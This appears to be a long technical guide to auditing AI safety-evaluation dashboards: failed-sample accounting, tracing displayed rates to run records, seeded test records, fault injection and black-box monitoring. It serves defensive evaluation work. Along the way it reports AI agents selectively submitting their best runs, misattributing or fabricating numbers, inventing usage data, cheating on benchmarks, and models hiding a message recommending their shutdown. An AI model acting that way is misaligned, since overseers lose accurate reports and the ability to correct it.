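Evaluators who exclude failed samples can try to show that this didn't distort their results. Among the evaluations discussed here, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) make this case most carefully, in *Propensity Inference*. The team, mainly at UK AISI, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings to learn which features of a setting lead a model to act in ways its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting it down. About 6% of samples failed, and another 1% failed at first but succeeded on an automatic retry.

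Errors can bias the conclusions only if they remove one kind of outcome more often than another. This could happen if the model's own output causes the error, for example by crashing the simulated setting. It could also happen if errors occur at random moments, because longer runs would then fail more often and might also have different outcomes from shorter ones.

Järviniemi and colleagues then searched the error messages. Over 95% of the failures came from external infrastructure, such as a step that fetches the key for the model's service. The failures were also bunched in time. Every new run failed for a short period, and then none did. The researchers concluded that most failures happened at the start of a run, before the model had written anything, and so couldn't depend on what it wrote.

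Models took unsanctioned actions in 132,669 samples, or 21.1%. If the 628,653 samples are the 94% that finished, about 40,000 are missing, and the rate over all attempts could be anywhere from 19.8% to 25.8%. If 95% of the missing samples failed before any output and can safely be ignored, the range narrows to 21.0%–21.4%.

The argument matters more for individual results. Claude Opus 4.5 took no unsanctioned action in 503 samples from one setting. If 6% of the attempts there also failed, about 32 are missing, and the rate could be as high as 6% if all of them would have included an unsanctioned action. The published counts for each model and setting include the samples collected and the unsanctioned actions, but not the failures. Readers can't infer failures from small sample counts either, because the team deliberately sampled some combinations more than others.

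Bunched failures also create a risk, because an outage can wipe out one part of a test. The study protects well against this. The program chose the features of each setting at random for every sample, so an outage should have affected all versions about equally, and the analysis allows each model and setting its own base rate. On balance, the argument is convincing for the study's main comparisons, but the claim that failures came before any output is inferred from error messages. Counting the failed records that contain model output would test that claim directly.

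A dashboard usually has less protection. Suppose the company's harness runs its 1,000 prompts in a fixed order, and an outage wipes out the last 200, which all concern weapons. If the model would have complied with 10% of those, 20 harmful answers are missing, and the true rate is 4.0%, not the 2.5% calculated from the other 800 prompts. The score would be wrong even though the errors came from outside the model, occurred close together and happened before the model produced any output.

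The best remedy is to rerun the failed prompts. If 190 of the 200 now produce a grade and 5 of those are harmful, the harmful rate among them is 2.6%. This is close to the 2.5% among the original 800, so leaving out the failures would have changed the score little in this case. Only ten prompts still lack a result, and the possible range for the harmful rate over all 1,000 prompts narrows from 2.0–22.0% to 2.5–3.5%.

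### The accounting rule

A dashboard can make all of this visible with one line of arithmetic:

```
attempts = graded + failed + excluded
```

Every attempt belongs to exactly one group. Graded attempts have a usable grade and count toward the rate. Failed attempts have no usable grade because something broke. Excluded attempts are those that a person or a written rule has removed, such as debugging runs or answers recorded during an outage, and each needs a reason. The page should display all four numbers beside the rate:

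```
Harmful-compliance rate: 2.5% (20 of 800 graded)
1,000 attempts = 800 graded + 200 failed + 0 excluded
Possible range if all attempts had a grade: 2.0% to 22.0%
```

The total has to come from the test plan, because an attempt that never started may leave no run record. A program that counts only the records it finds would report a total that adds up but is too small. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, divides scored runs by planned runs and reports 2,062 of 2,073 for its additional experiments. It doesn't treat the 11 unscored runs as refusals or successful restraint. It still scores runs in which the agent makes invalid tool calls or other mistakes, so an agent can't improve its record by breaking its own test.

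Reruns count as new attempts, and the failures they replace stay in the count. In a second experiment, Hirota and colleagues had agents score short passages of writing. Of the 135 trials they started, 23 produced nothing usable and 4 were excluded because of serious gaps. They then ran replacements for those 4, so the line for that experiment would be 139 = 112 + 23 + 4. For the company's test after the reruns, it would be 1,200 = 990 + 210 + 0, with a note that ten prompts still have no result.

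The page also needs a separate line for each model and test, because an average can hide a single bad run, as it did with the panel that reached 37.87%. If the groups don't add up to the planned total, the tile should show no rate until someone has found the missing attempts.

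## Tracing a displayed number to its records and recomputing it

A line such as "1,000 attempts = 800 graded + 200 failed + 0 excluded" makes a tile easier to check, but a developer can type in four counts as easily as one rate. To find out where the figures came from, an auditor must trace their lineage, the documented chain from a displayed figure back through each calculation to its run records. The auditor then recomputes the figure from those records with code independent of the dashboard.

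### From the tile to the database

The auditor starts by saving what the page shows, since a live figure may change within an hour. The capture should include the number, its label, any filters set on the page, and the exact time with its time zone. Without the time, nobody can later work out which 24 hours the tile covered.

The auditor next finds the network request that brought the number to the page. A web browser's developer tools list these requests, and the response often gives the rate to more decimal places than the tile. If no response contains the number, someone may have typed it into the page, or the server may have inserted a live figure before sending the page. The auditor has to read the server's code to tell which happened.

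A successful request doesn't settle the matter either. As *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) points out, a well-formed response can contain a wrong number, and a server could send a constant 0.02 in this way. The auditor therefore needs the query that the server sends to its database, which might look like this:

```
SELECT 100.0 * sum(harmful) / count(*)
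FROM runs_staging
WHERE model = 'assistant-latest'
  AND finished_at > now() - interval '24 hours'
```

This query does a real calculation, but the table's name suggests test data, and `assistant-latest` may have pointed to two different models during the day. The query also divides by every record, including the failed attempts, which gives 2.0%. Replacing `count(*)` with `count(harmful)` would exclude ungraded records and return 2.5%.

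Replit recommends a short version of this check in its guide to building dashboards with its agent. It advises users to verify at least one number against the source and, if the numbers look wrong, to ask the agent to show the query. An auditor should also confirm in the database's log that the program runs the query the agent shows.

The auditor then reads the code between the query and the tile, including the branches that run after an error or an empty result. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (Cao, Gang and Veluri, 2026) examines this kind of code in FLARE, a set of financial tests for language models. One test asks a model to classify 200 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. A small DeepSeek model produced 200 outputs that named neither option. FLARE's code matched one output to an option through a list of synonyms and filled in "good" for the other 199. Since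 66% of the applicants were good risks, the model scored 66.0%. The code had a flag for missing answers, but it could never be triggered because the default had already replaced them.

Reading the code helps only if the live server runs the same code with known settings. The auditor should get the version identifier from the running server and check on that server which database it uses and whether demonstration mode is on.

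### Recomputing the rate

Once the auditor has identified the database, they export the run records for the period shown on the tile. It's better to export directly from the database than to use the dashboard's download button, which may apply the same faulty filter as the tile. *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office's guide for auditors of government programs, recommends getting the record-level file behind a summary figure where possible. It suggests comparing the number of records with the organization's own totals and checking for duplicates, missing values and dates outside the valid period.

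The recomputation needs its own code, because rerunning the dashboard's function would repeat its mistakes. But independent code can measure something slightly different. Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, tested whether a short text description of a mechanical part helped a model write the program that draws it. When Xiao scored the results with code that shared nothing with the software behind the descriptions, their benefit roughly halved. Almost all of the drop came from a new requirement that the program run. An auditor should therefore write down how the rate is defined, including how it treats failed attempts, before writing any code.

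Suppose the export contains 1,015 records, 22 of them harmful, which gives 2.2% instead of 2.0%. Ten records are duplicates from a resumed run, one of them harmful. Another five, one of them harmful, finished after the auditor captured the tile. Removing all fifteen leaves 1,000 records and 20 harmful answers, which explains the whole difference. The auditor should compare both counts as well as the rate, because 16 harmful answers out of 800 would also give 2.0%.

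A difference that makes the model look better needs an explanation too. *ReproBridge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce machine-learning results, treats a score as a mismatch if it falls too far on either side of the published one. Its reference results must also link each score to the code version, the scripts, the environment, the settings, the raw outputs and the method of aggregation. A similar record for the tile could look like this:

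```
displayed    2.0%, "last 24 hours", captured December 4, 2026, 09:12 UTC
request      /api/harmful-rate?model=assistant-latest
code         version 7f3a91c, read from the live server
database     production, table "runs"
records      1,000: 20 harmful, 780 harmless, 200 failed
recomputed   20 / 1,000 = 2.0%
note         failed attempts count as harmless; 2.5% without them
```

When the recomputed figure doesn't match the displayed one, it helps to find the earliest stage at which the numbers differ. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing the figures in AI-written financial reports, records the first logged stage whose output disagrees with the reference answer for each number. If the database returns 2.5% and the server sends 2.0%, the auditor can examine the server's code instead of the grader.

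A team can make recomputation routine. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, evaluated a fault-detection method in a simulator and published a script that recalculates their results from the saved rows, without relying on the saved endpoint summaries. The script repeats 56 checks, along with the statistical bounds, model fits and pass-or-fail decisions, and confirms that all 1,440 planned cases and 21,600 rows are present. Anyone with the files can run it, but it can't show that the rows are genuine, which requires separate proof that nobody altered them. *Only Means Only* (2026), a study of image-editing scores, has a script with a stricter output rule: it prints a table row only if it can derive that row again from the underlying records. A dashboard could do the same by leaving a tile blank when recomputation fails.

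The checking software can also fail. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working agent system, reports that 67 checks had been executing empty strings, so they tested nothing. Cao and colleagues use a program that compares the numbers in their paper with recalculated results and stops if a recalculation script fails. To guard against faulty checks, they plant known errors and require the program to catch every one.

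### Tracing in both directions

Tracing a displayed number back to its records can reveal a figure with no basis, but not a run that the dashboard left out. Suppose the company tested its model twice in one day, with rates of 2.0% and 6.0%, and someone tagged only the better run "final". If the query selects only runs with that tag, an auditor who starts at the tile will find 1,000 genuine records and a correct calculation, but won't find the other run.

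The auditor would find omitted runs by picking runs from the harness's logs or the test plan and checking that each one appears in a displayed figure or in a list of exclusions with a reason. For databases in general, GAO recommends tracing from source documents to the database to find gaps, and from the database back to the documents to find ineligible or incorrect entries. A random sample of records can also give an estimate of the error rate.

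AI agents have reported results selectively in this way. In InnovationEval, a test of AI research ability described by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Each submitted number would have passed a check that traced it from the display to its records.

As well as counting the records, the auditor should match them to the planned prompts one by one, because a correct total can hide errors that cancel out. If one prompt is missing from the company's test and another appears twice, the total is still 1,000. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran three security scanners on 170 files and confirmed that no combination of scanner and file was missing, duplicated or unexpected among the 510 executions.

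Forward tracing is also useful after someone finds a fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) treats each score as data with a lineage. Given a defective tool, its script identifies the data the tool should have written, finds the parts of the scoring code that read that data, and lists every task whose verdict depends on it. A company that finds a broken grader could use the same method to list every dashboard tile and past report that relied on that grader.

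### Comparing the records with an outside log

Both directions start from records that the company holds. If its systems lost a run, or someone deleted one, the remaining records may still agree with each other. A model provider's usage or billing log offers an outside count, because it should record each call to the provider's model.

The comparison is easiest if the company uses a separate account key for evaluations, so that other traffic doesn't mix with the test. The auditor obtains the provider's count directly from the provider's account page, for the same model and hours, and works out how many calls to expect:

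```
expected calls = attempts + retries - reused answers - calls that never arrived
```

In the example, suppose 150 of the 200 failed attempts never reached the provider and the other 50 timed out after the provider accepted them. With no retries or reused answers, the provider's log should contain 1,000 − 150 = 850 calls. The auditor also has to check whether the provider counts calls that time out and which time zone its log uses.

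| Calls in the provider's log | Explanation to investigate |
|---|---|
| 850 | The log agrees with the run records |
| 0 | The answers came from a cache, a mock or another provider |
| 50 | Someone ran a small trial set, and the other records came from elsewhere |
| 1,700 | A second run is missing from the records |

If the grader is also a model, the same check applies to its calls. For 800 grades, the log should contain at least 800 grader calls, unless the harness sends several answers in one call. If it contains none, the grader may be a stub.

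Token counts make the comparison stricter. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, tracks the cost of each message from the usage figures that OpenAI returns with each response. It also keeps a resumed run's new costs separate from its inherited ones, so that the same spending isn't counted twice. An evaluation team could store the same usage figures in its run records and compare their sum with the provider's total. The stored figures alone are weak evidence because an agent can invent them. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one agent wrote a mock reply with plausible usage data.

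The log can show that the calls took place, but not that the company graded the answers correctly. It is also weaker evidence when the company runs the model on its own servers, because the company then controls both sets of records.

### Searching the code for stand-in values

Searching the code for suspicious values is fast and can cover parts of the program that a reader might skip. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, includes a mechanical check for hardcoded answers. It extracts the fixed numbers and strings from a code change, compares them with those in the tests, and has each match judged individually. For the tile, an auditor could search the code, settings and data files for terms such as these:

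```
0.02   2.0   "2.0%"               the displayed value in its various forms
sample   mock   demo   dummy      names that suggest stand-in data
or 0   catch   default            values returned after an error or no data
random   TODO                     generated values and unfinished code
```

Most matches will be harmless. A 0.02 could be an alert threshold or the width of a page margin, and test files are supposed to contain mocks. *TestJack* treats common constants such as 0 as usually benign and exact expected outputs as suspicious. That is reasonable for coding tests, but on a safety dashboard a default of 0 looks like perfect behavior, so the auditor should read every place where the code substitutes it.

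The search will also miss some numbers that don't come from live data. A sample file with one harmful record out of fifty gives 2.0% without containing that number, and a constant may be stored in a database or an online settings service. FLARE's default would be hard to find by searching for its score, 0.66, because the code contains the word "good" instead.

General-purpose checking tools may not help much. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in code changes to open-source projects. Nine free analysis tools with their standard settings together found 8 of them, and a commercial checker from Wynter's own company found all 31. The defects broke project rules, such as a ban on console output in certain code, and were not false default values, so the detection rates may be different for false defaults. But "the live dashboard must never read the sample file" is also a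 project rule, and a general tool can't check it unless someone adds it.

Another way to find a default is to calculate the score it would produce and look for that score on the display. FLARE includes a set of yes-or-no questions about news headlines, and its code counts any output that isn't exactly "Yes" as a no. A model that never gives that exact output scores 0.5995. Cao and colleagues found that 9 of the 34 published scores were exactly 0.5995. They ran five of those nine models themselves, and none produced an output the code would accept as "Yes". In one case a model had written "Yes" twice, on separate lines, and the code recorded a no.

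The match is strong evidence because few other patterns of answers give 0.5995 to four decimal places. A match with a dashboard figure of "2.0%" would be weaker evidence, since many real results would round to it.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

Static searches look for values that nobody measured, so they miss real numbers that are misplaced. *Beyond fabrication*, by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, found such numbers in AI-written papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific studies. A language model had judged each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 had passed its integrity checks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues analyzed all 540 judgments and then labeled 256 numbers by hand. They traced 158 to the right result, and 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 53, 47 were in the agent's files but described something else,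 and 6 had no source there. Those 47 make up 89% of the 53, or 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the papers' numbers.

In one paper, an agent reported the baseline's score as the new method's. Another paper gave a single run's result as the average of three. A third reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but in the agent's files 1.57 was the number of seconds one step took. A dashboard tile might similarly show the rate for one category of prompts as the overall rate.

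Checking that a number appears somewhere in the records does little to catch such errors. This test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also accepted 88% of the wrong values that the researchers made by slightly changing the reported ones.

They therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label a matching value in the result files. Its score is

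```
score = shared words / sqrt(distinct words in both × words around the claim)
```

The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of ten nearby decoy values. For a reported value of 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, or 92%. On papers set aside for the final test, they could trace 27 of 29, and the checker certified about 23% of all the numbers.

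The other 77% may still be correct. Annotators could trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that a person review them. A language model given the same evidence recognized far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. In the final comparison, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable. These results come from one benchmark and two annotators on the research team, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

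The method depends on good labels. Suppose a tile is labeled "harmful compliance rate" and a stored value is labeled "harmful rate previous model". The labels share two of five distinct words, which gives 2 / √(5 × 3) ≈ 0.52, well above the threshold. The checker could certify the wrong model's rate because the tile doesn't name the model.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues advise readers to ask which run produced a number, instead of whether the number appears in the files. They also advise developers to insert values from result files automatically, since retyping makes it easy to attach a number to the wrong result. They expect this to remove most of the errors they saw, though they didn't test it. A program can still insert a value from the wrong file, so the dashboard should fetch the rate with its run identifier, model and period, and not display it if any of these differs from the tile's label.

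### Evidence that a computation took place

A correctly labeled result file could still be fabricated. To check for this, Garikaparthi and colleagues have a second AI agent inspect each finished run in *ResearchGym*. Its instructions include a stage called "Verify Computation Occurred", in which it looks for logs that progress realistically, intermediate outputs, and saved models with plausible sizes and dates. A crash or early stop counts against any result reported as coming from a completed run, as does a number that appears in the run's transcript before the evaluation has started.

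The inspector then traces each reported figure to an exact file or log line, checks that it comes from test data, and confirms that the average includes every required run exactly once. It also compares the grading scripts with the originals and searches for constants that match the reported scores. Manual review confirmed that every run the inspector labeled suspicious involved cheating, but the inspector may have missed other cases.

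Most of these steps are easy to apply to the tile. The 1,000 records should have start and end times that fit the model's speed, and the rate should be timestamped after the last grade. If the code's history contains "2.0%" from a week before the run, the auditor has good reason to suspect a placeholder.

Recomputation needs a clear rule about stored answers. *RECLAIM* (2026), another benchmark on reproducing research, lets agents use published models, datasets and code, but they must compute the graded number during the current run from that run's outputs. By that rule, a "last 24 hours" tile may use last month's prompts but not last month's answers. *RECLAIM* applies the same checks to the baseline in any comparison, because a baseline that nobody ran can make a new method look better than it is. If a tile shows "down from 3.1% last week", both the current number and the 3.1% therefore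 need to be traced.

### Fallbacks that appear only during a failure

An auditor can complete every step above and still miss a fallback value, because the recomputed number will match the displayed one whenever the database responds. The code that would display a constant 2.0% runs only during an outage.

Reading the code may reveal the line, but the auditor could overlook it or lack access to a supplier's code. If the company keeps a history of what the tile displayed, the auditor can also pick a past day with a logged outage and compare the displayed rate with that day's records. Without such a history, someone has to cause a failure in a safe copy of the system and check what the tile displays.

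## Changing the input to see whether the display responds

When a program computes a figure from records, changing the records has to change the figure, and anyone who knows the formula can predict the new value. An auditor can therefore test a dashboard by altering its input and checking whether the displayed figure changes as predicted. This works even without access to the code, and it can trigger the fallbacks that tracing misses.

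The auditor can add records with known grades, disconnect the data source, or alter the whole set of records in a way that has a known effect on the rate. The auditor should write down the expected reading before each test, because afterwards it is tempting to accept any change in the reading as a pass.

### Adding seeded records

A seeded record is a run record with a known grade that an auditor inserts to see whether the display changes as predicted. Suppose the auditor adds 50 records, all graded harmful, to the company's database. The database now holds 1,050 attempts, 850 of them graded and 70 graded harmful.

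| What the program does | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a constant | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Divides by all attempts | 20 / 1,000 = 2.0% | 70 / 1,050 = 6.7% |
| Divides by graded attempts | 20 / 800 = 2.5% | 70 / 850 = 8.2% |

One test distinguishes the three programs, but the reading before the test also matters. If the tile went from 2.0% to 8.2%, the program would now be dividing by graded attempts, and the 2.0% couldn't have come from the same calculation. The 2.0% may have been a stale value that the page replaced when it refreshed.

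The test has five steps:

1. Save the tile and export the records behind it.
2. Write down the reading that each plausible formula would give.
3. Insert the records with current times, the right model name and new IDs, and keep a list of the IDs elsewhere.
4. Wait until the page has refreshed and any cache has expired, then save the tile again.
5. Delete the seeded records and check that the tile returns to its old value, allowing for real attempts that arrived or dropped out of the period in the meantime.

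If a tile stays at 2.0% after the input changes, the figure may be hardcoded, the program may be reading a sample file or a test database, or a filter may be rejecting the new records. The auditor has to trace the figure to find out which.

Fifty seeded records are enough to rule out a coincidence. With 1,000 attempts a day and a true rate of 2%, chance typically moves the reading by about 0.4 points a day, and a tile that shows random numbers between 1.5% and 2.5% moves by a similar amount. A single seeded record would raise the rate only to 2.1%, which is within that variation. Fifty raise it to 6.7%, a change more than ten times the usual variation.

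Once the tile has responded, the auditor can add records that the tile should exclude, such as 50 harmful ones dated last week or filed under another model's name. If the rate changes, the program isn't applying its date or model filter. This test has to come second because a tile showing a constant would also pass it.

### Cutting off the source

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system responds. *FastFI* (2026), a paper on testing networked services, describes it as a way to expose hidden flaws and notes that error-handling code is often defective. To test the tile, the auditor blocks the dashboard's connection to the database in a copy of the system, waits for any cache to expire and reloads the page. The tile should show that it has no data. If it has a fallback, it will show 2.0%, 0.0% or yesterday's rate without any warning.

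Blocking the connection tests only one branch of the code. Grafana, a widely used dashboard and alerting tool, distinguishes between a query that fails, a query that succeeds but returns no data, and a "missing series", where one group of results disappears while the others keep arriving. The auditor should produce all three by blocking the connection, pointing the page at an empty table, and removing the results for one category of prompts.

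Revoking the dashboard's permission to read the database is also a useful test. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes an agent system in which a backup failed for 60 days. The tools its operators used to investigate had also lost permission to look, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. The operators now record "denied" separately from "empty".

Alerts need the same test because a company may rely on them to warn it when the rate is too high. According to Grafana's *No Data and Error states*, an alert rule by default raises a separate alert when its query returns no data. Users can instead set the rule to return to normal or keep its last state, but Grafana warns against relying on the last state alone where strict monitoring is critical.

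A missing series is more likely to mislead. If an alert is firing for one category and that category's data stops arriving, Grafana waits for two checks, returns the alert to normal and sends a notice that it has been resolved. A company could read this as good news about weapons prompts when its harness had only stopped sending them. Grafana attaches the reason to the alert, so the team can include it in the notice. Grafana's guide also suggests adding `OR on() vector(0)` to a query where missing data isn't a problem, so that the query returns 0 when there is no data. On a harmful-compliance tile, that 0 would appear as a perfect score, so an auditor should search the queries for this clause.

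An injected fault proves something only if it reaches the part under test. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of faults in AI agent systems, requires each fault to have a genuine target. For example, a misdirected call must reach a tool that behaves differently from the intended one. On a dashboard, cutting off a database that the page wasn't using would leave the tile unchanged and could make a live value look like a fallback. The auditor should check in the database's log that the page's queries were arriving before the cutoff and stopped after it.

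The study's software also writes every injected fault to a separate record. A related tool, described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), can inject timeouts, rate-limit errors and network errors, and labels the affected part of the log as injected. Without this label, someone might later count the auditor's test as a real outage.

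If the page lets users choose dates, anyone can select a period before the tests began. The page should then show "no data". This checks how the page handles an empty result without disturbing the system, but it can't show what happens when a query fails.

### Changing all the records at once

Even when nobody knows the right answer, we can sometimes say how two answers should be related. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) built a testing method on this idea in *Metamorphic Testing*. For example, it is hard to check whether a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route back must have the same length, so two different lengths reveal an error.

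The method also checks for faults behind answers that happen to be correct. In one example, a faulty search program correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Searching for either of its neighbors, 18 or 40, exposes the fault.

For the tile, the auditor alters every record in a copy of the database and compares the new reading with the old one.

| Change to the records | Rate over all attempts | Rate over graded attempts | Constant |
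|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Duplicate every record under a new ID | 40 / 2,000 = 2.0% | 40 / 1,600 = 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Delete the harmful records | 0 / 980 = 0.0% | 0 / 780 = 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Swap the grades "harmful" and "harmless" | 780 / 1,000 = 78.0% | 780 / 800 = 97.5% | 2.0% |

Duplicating the records should leave the rate unchanged. This test catches a program that counts the harmful answers but divides by a hard-coded 1,000, because its tile would rise to 4.0%. A tile that shows a constant also passes, so the test is only useful alongside a change that should alter the rate.

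Swapping the grades is more informative. Suppose the harness had stored the 200 failed attempts as "harmless" instead of leaving them ungraded. The tile would still read 2.0% at the start, but after the swap it would read 98.0% instead of 78.0%, because 980 records would have changed to "harmful". This would show that the failures had been recorded as good results before they reached the database.

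Chen and colleagues say that tests in a system already in use should not modify its database. Some relations can be checked with only the page's own filters. If the page shows counts, the harmful answers from the morning and the afternoon must add up to the day's total, say 6 + 14 = 20. A hardcoded count of 20 would fail this check because the two periods would add up to 40. Rates are less useful. With 600 attempts in the morning and 400 in the afternoon, the correct rates of 1.0% and 3.5% have a weighted average of 2.0%, but so would a hardcoded 2.0% for each period.

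### Where the change enters

A test covers only the stages that the changed input passes through. The 50 seeded records already have grades, so they bypass the grader. Suppose a developer replaced the company's grader with a stub that always returns "safe", just after the real grader had finished the day's 800 answers. The seeded records would still raise the tile to 6.7%, and the auditor might conclude that everything worked.

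To also test the grader, the auditor can give it 50 answers that people have already judged clearly harmful. A working grader should bring the tile close to 6.7%, give or take a few grading mistakes. The stub would count all 50 as harmless, lowering the tile to 20 / 1,050, or 1.9%. To also test the harness, the auditor can have it send 50 extra prompts to a stand-in model that always returns a known harmful answer.

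| Where the change enters | Stages covered | A fault that the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run records | Aggregation, query and display | A grader that passes everything |
| Answers waiting for a grade | The grader and everything after it | Old answers from a cache |
| Prompts for a stand-in model | The harness and everything after it, but not the real model | Real prompts that go to the wrong model |

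Comparing the results helps locate a fault. If seeded records move the tile correctly but seeded answers don't, the problem is in the grader or in the way the harness saves its grades.

Disconnecting part of the system also tests whether the display responds. Disconnecting the database tests the query and the display, while disconnecting the model's server makes every attempt fail, which tests how the program counts failures. If all 1,000 attempts fail and none are graded, the tile should show no rate, but a program that counts failures as harmless will show 0.0%.

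### Running the tests continuously

Later code changes could invalidate the auditor's findings, so some of these tests should run on a schedule. Engineers call this black-box monitoring, which Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines as testing "externally visible behavior as a user would see it". DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, a guide from a software research program, describes sending input as a customer might. Google points out that only an end-to-end test can detect a server that returns a success code with the wrong content.

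*When Errors Become Narratives* provides some evidence that looking at the finished output matters. A person reading the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks kept passing through most of the incidents. The study left out any failure that the tests caught in time, so the comparison is unfair to them, but it does suggest that their coverage had a large gap.

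A scheduled known-answer test could fill part of that gap. Every hour, a program deletes its previous test records and gives the grader 50 new answers under an invented model name, such as `audit-model`. It then opens that model's tile and reads the rate. If 10 of the 50 answers are clearly harmful, the tile should show 20.0%. The number of harmful answers should change between batches, for example from 10 to 17 (34.0%), because otherwise a tile stuck on the first result would keep passing.

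*Alerting*, a guide for the widely used open-source monitoring system Prometheus, recommends one black-box test through the whole chain over separate alerts on each part. Separate checks still help show which part broke.

The team also needs an alert for signals that stop. As Grafana explains, Prometheus doesn't fire an alert when a query returns nothing, so a rule such as "warn if the rate exceeds 3%" stays quiet when the harness dies. Prometheus' *Query functions* describes a function for this case, which returns 1 only when no matching data exists:

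```
absent(harmful_rate{model="assistant-latest"})
```

This rule would miss a program that keeps sending out last week's rate, because data would still exist. A second alert should therefore fire when too much time has passed since the last successful run. Prometheus suggests allowing at least enough time for two full runs, so a job that takes an hour and starts every four hours would get a limit of ten hours. By the same arithmetic, a daily test that takes two hours would get a limit of 52 hours, and a tile labeled "last 24 hours" would have been out of date for more than a day when the alert fired. Prometheus recommends running a job more often if a single failed run would be a problem. Running the test every eight hours would lower the limit to 20 hours.

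Alerts can also break, and their silence then looks like a sign that nothing is wrong. A common safeguard is an alert that fires all the time, so that its silence signals a fault. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* documents one such alert, and PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* explains how to set it up. A rule that is always true sends a message to an outside service every few minutes, and the service notifies someone if the message doesn't arrive. According to a Red Hat bug report, a test of the company's OpenShift platform fails if the Watchdog alert has any gaps or changes, and one run recorded 29,619 changes.

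The outside service is essential. *Always Firing Alerts*, by the database company Yellowbrick, documents a Watchdog alert that the software discards to avoid noise. With that setting alone, someone who checked the list of alerts could still see that Watchdog had stopped, but nobody would receive a warning. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked the messages, another alarm wrote a warning to a log without notifying anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking. The operators then adopted a rule that an alert must not depend on the system it watches.

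The usual Watchdog rule contains only the constant 1, so it tests whether alerts are delivered but not the data behind them. A team could combine it with the known-answer test by setting an alert to fire whenever the rate for `audit-model` is above 10%. Every test batch exceeds that rate, so the alert should fire continuously. If it stops, the fault could be anywhere from the grader to the message service.

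Operators should test every new check by deliberately causing a failure it is meant to catch. The operators discovered the 67 checks that had been running empty code for months when they broke something on purpose and the new check didn't fail.

### Keeping test records out of real figures

Seeded records distort the figures they are used to test. During the test, the company's tile would show 6.7%, an automatic rule might block a release, and someone might copy the number into a report.

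Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for decades. In 1996, the US standards institute NIST described an "integrated test facility" in *A Manager's Guide for Monitoring Data Integrity in Financial Systems*. The auditor creates a fictitious store or division inside the live system, processes test transactions for it in the normal way, and compares the results with figures calculated beforehand. Each test record carries a unique identification code, and further procedures keep test data out of final reports and other applications. On a dashboard, the invented `audit-model` plays the role of the fictitious store or division.

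NIST recommends building the test facility into a system from the start, because adding it later can require an almost complete redesign. *A Simultaneous-Parallel Approach To Testing Computerized Systems* (Lainhart and Snyder, 1977) proposes a method that takes less work for existing systems. One small program separates the test transactions from the live ones after they enter the system, the usual programs process each set, and another small program merges the results for output, though management reports stay separate. Many dashboards can already separate results by model, so the extra work may be small.

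A test with a dummy model would expose a page that shows 2.0% for every model, but not code that returns 0.02 only for `assistant-latest`. The auditor should therefore also test the real tile at least once, either in a copy or on the live page at an agreed time, with automatic rules paused and a note of when the test records were added and removed.

### When the copy differs from the original

Testing a copy avoids contaminating the original, but the copy may behave differently. *Auditing in a computer-based environment*, from the accountancy body ACCA, explains that processing test data in a separate run protects the client's accounts, but the auditor can't be fully sure that the system treats live data the same way. People may also behave differently during a test. Lainhart and Snyder observed that computer operators take special care with the "auditor's run".

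*When Errors Become Narratives* describes a program that looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it somewhere else, so the program fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. Its tests passed throughout because the test files were set up with the same wrong assumption about location.

The auditor can reduce the risk by comparing the code version and settings of the two systems, loading the exported records into the copy, and confirming that the copy shows the same 2.0% before changing anything. The auditor can then run read-only tests on the live page. Disconnecting a live source is riskier. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of how microservices recover from faults, advises starting with a narrow scope and a way to undo the change. For the dashboard, that could mean blocking one page server from reading the database for a few minutes while the harness keeps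 writing to it.

### Systems that respond only during a test

These methods assume that the dashboard treats test records like any others. Volkswagen broke the equivalent assumption in emissions testing. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reported that the EPA responded by adding tests designed to find such software.

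A rigged dashboard could do the same with one line of code that calculates the rate for `audit-model` and returns 0.02 for everything else. It could also detect the format of the test IDs, or the arrival of 50 harmful records in the same second. Lainhart and Snyder told auditors to check that the system didn't treat test data differently and to watch for program changes that affected only test data. An auditor can search the code for the dummy model's name if the supplier allows it, but the search is only useful if the live server runs the same code.

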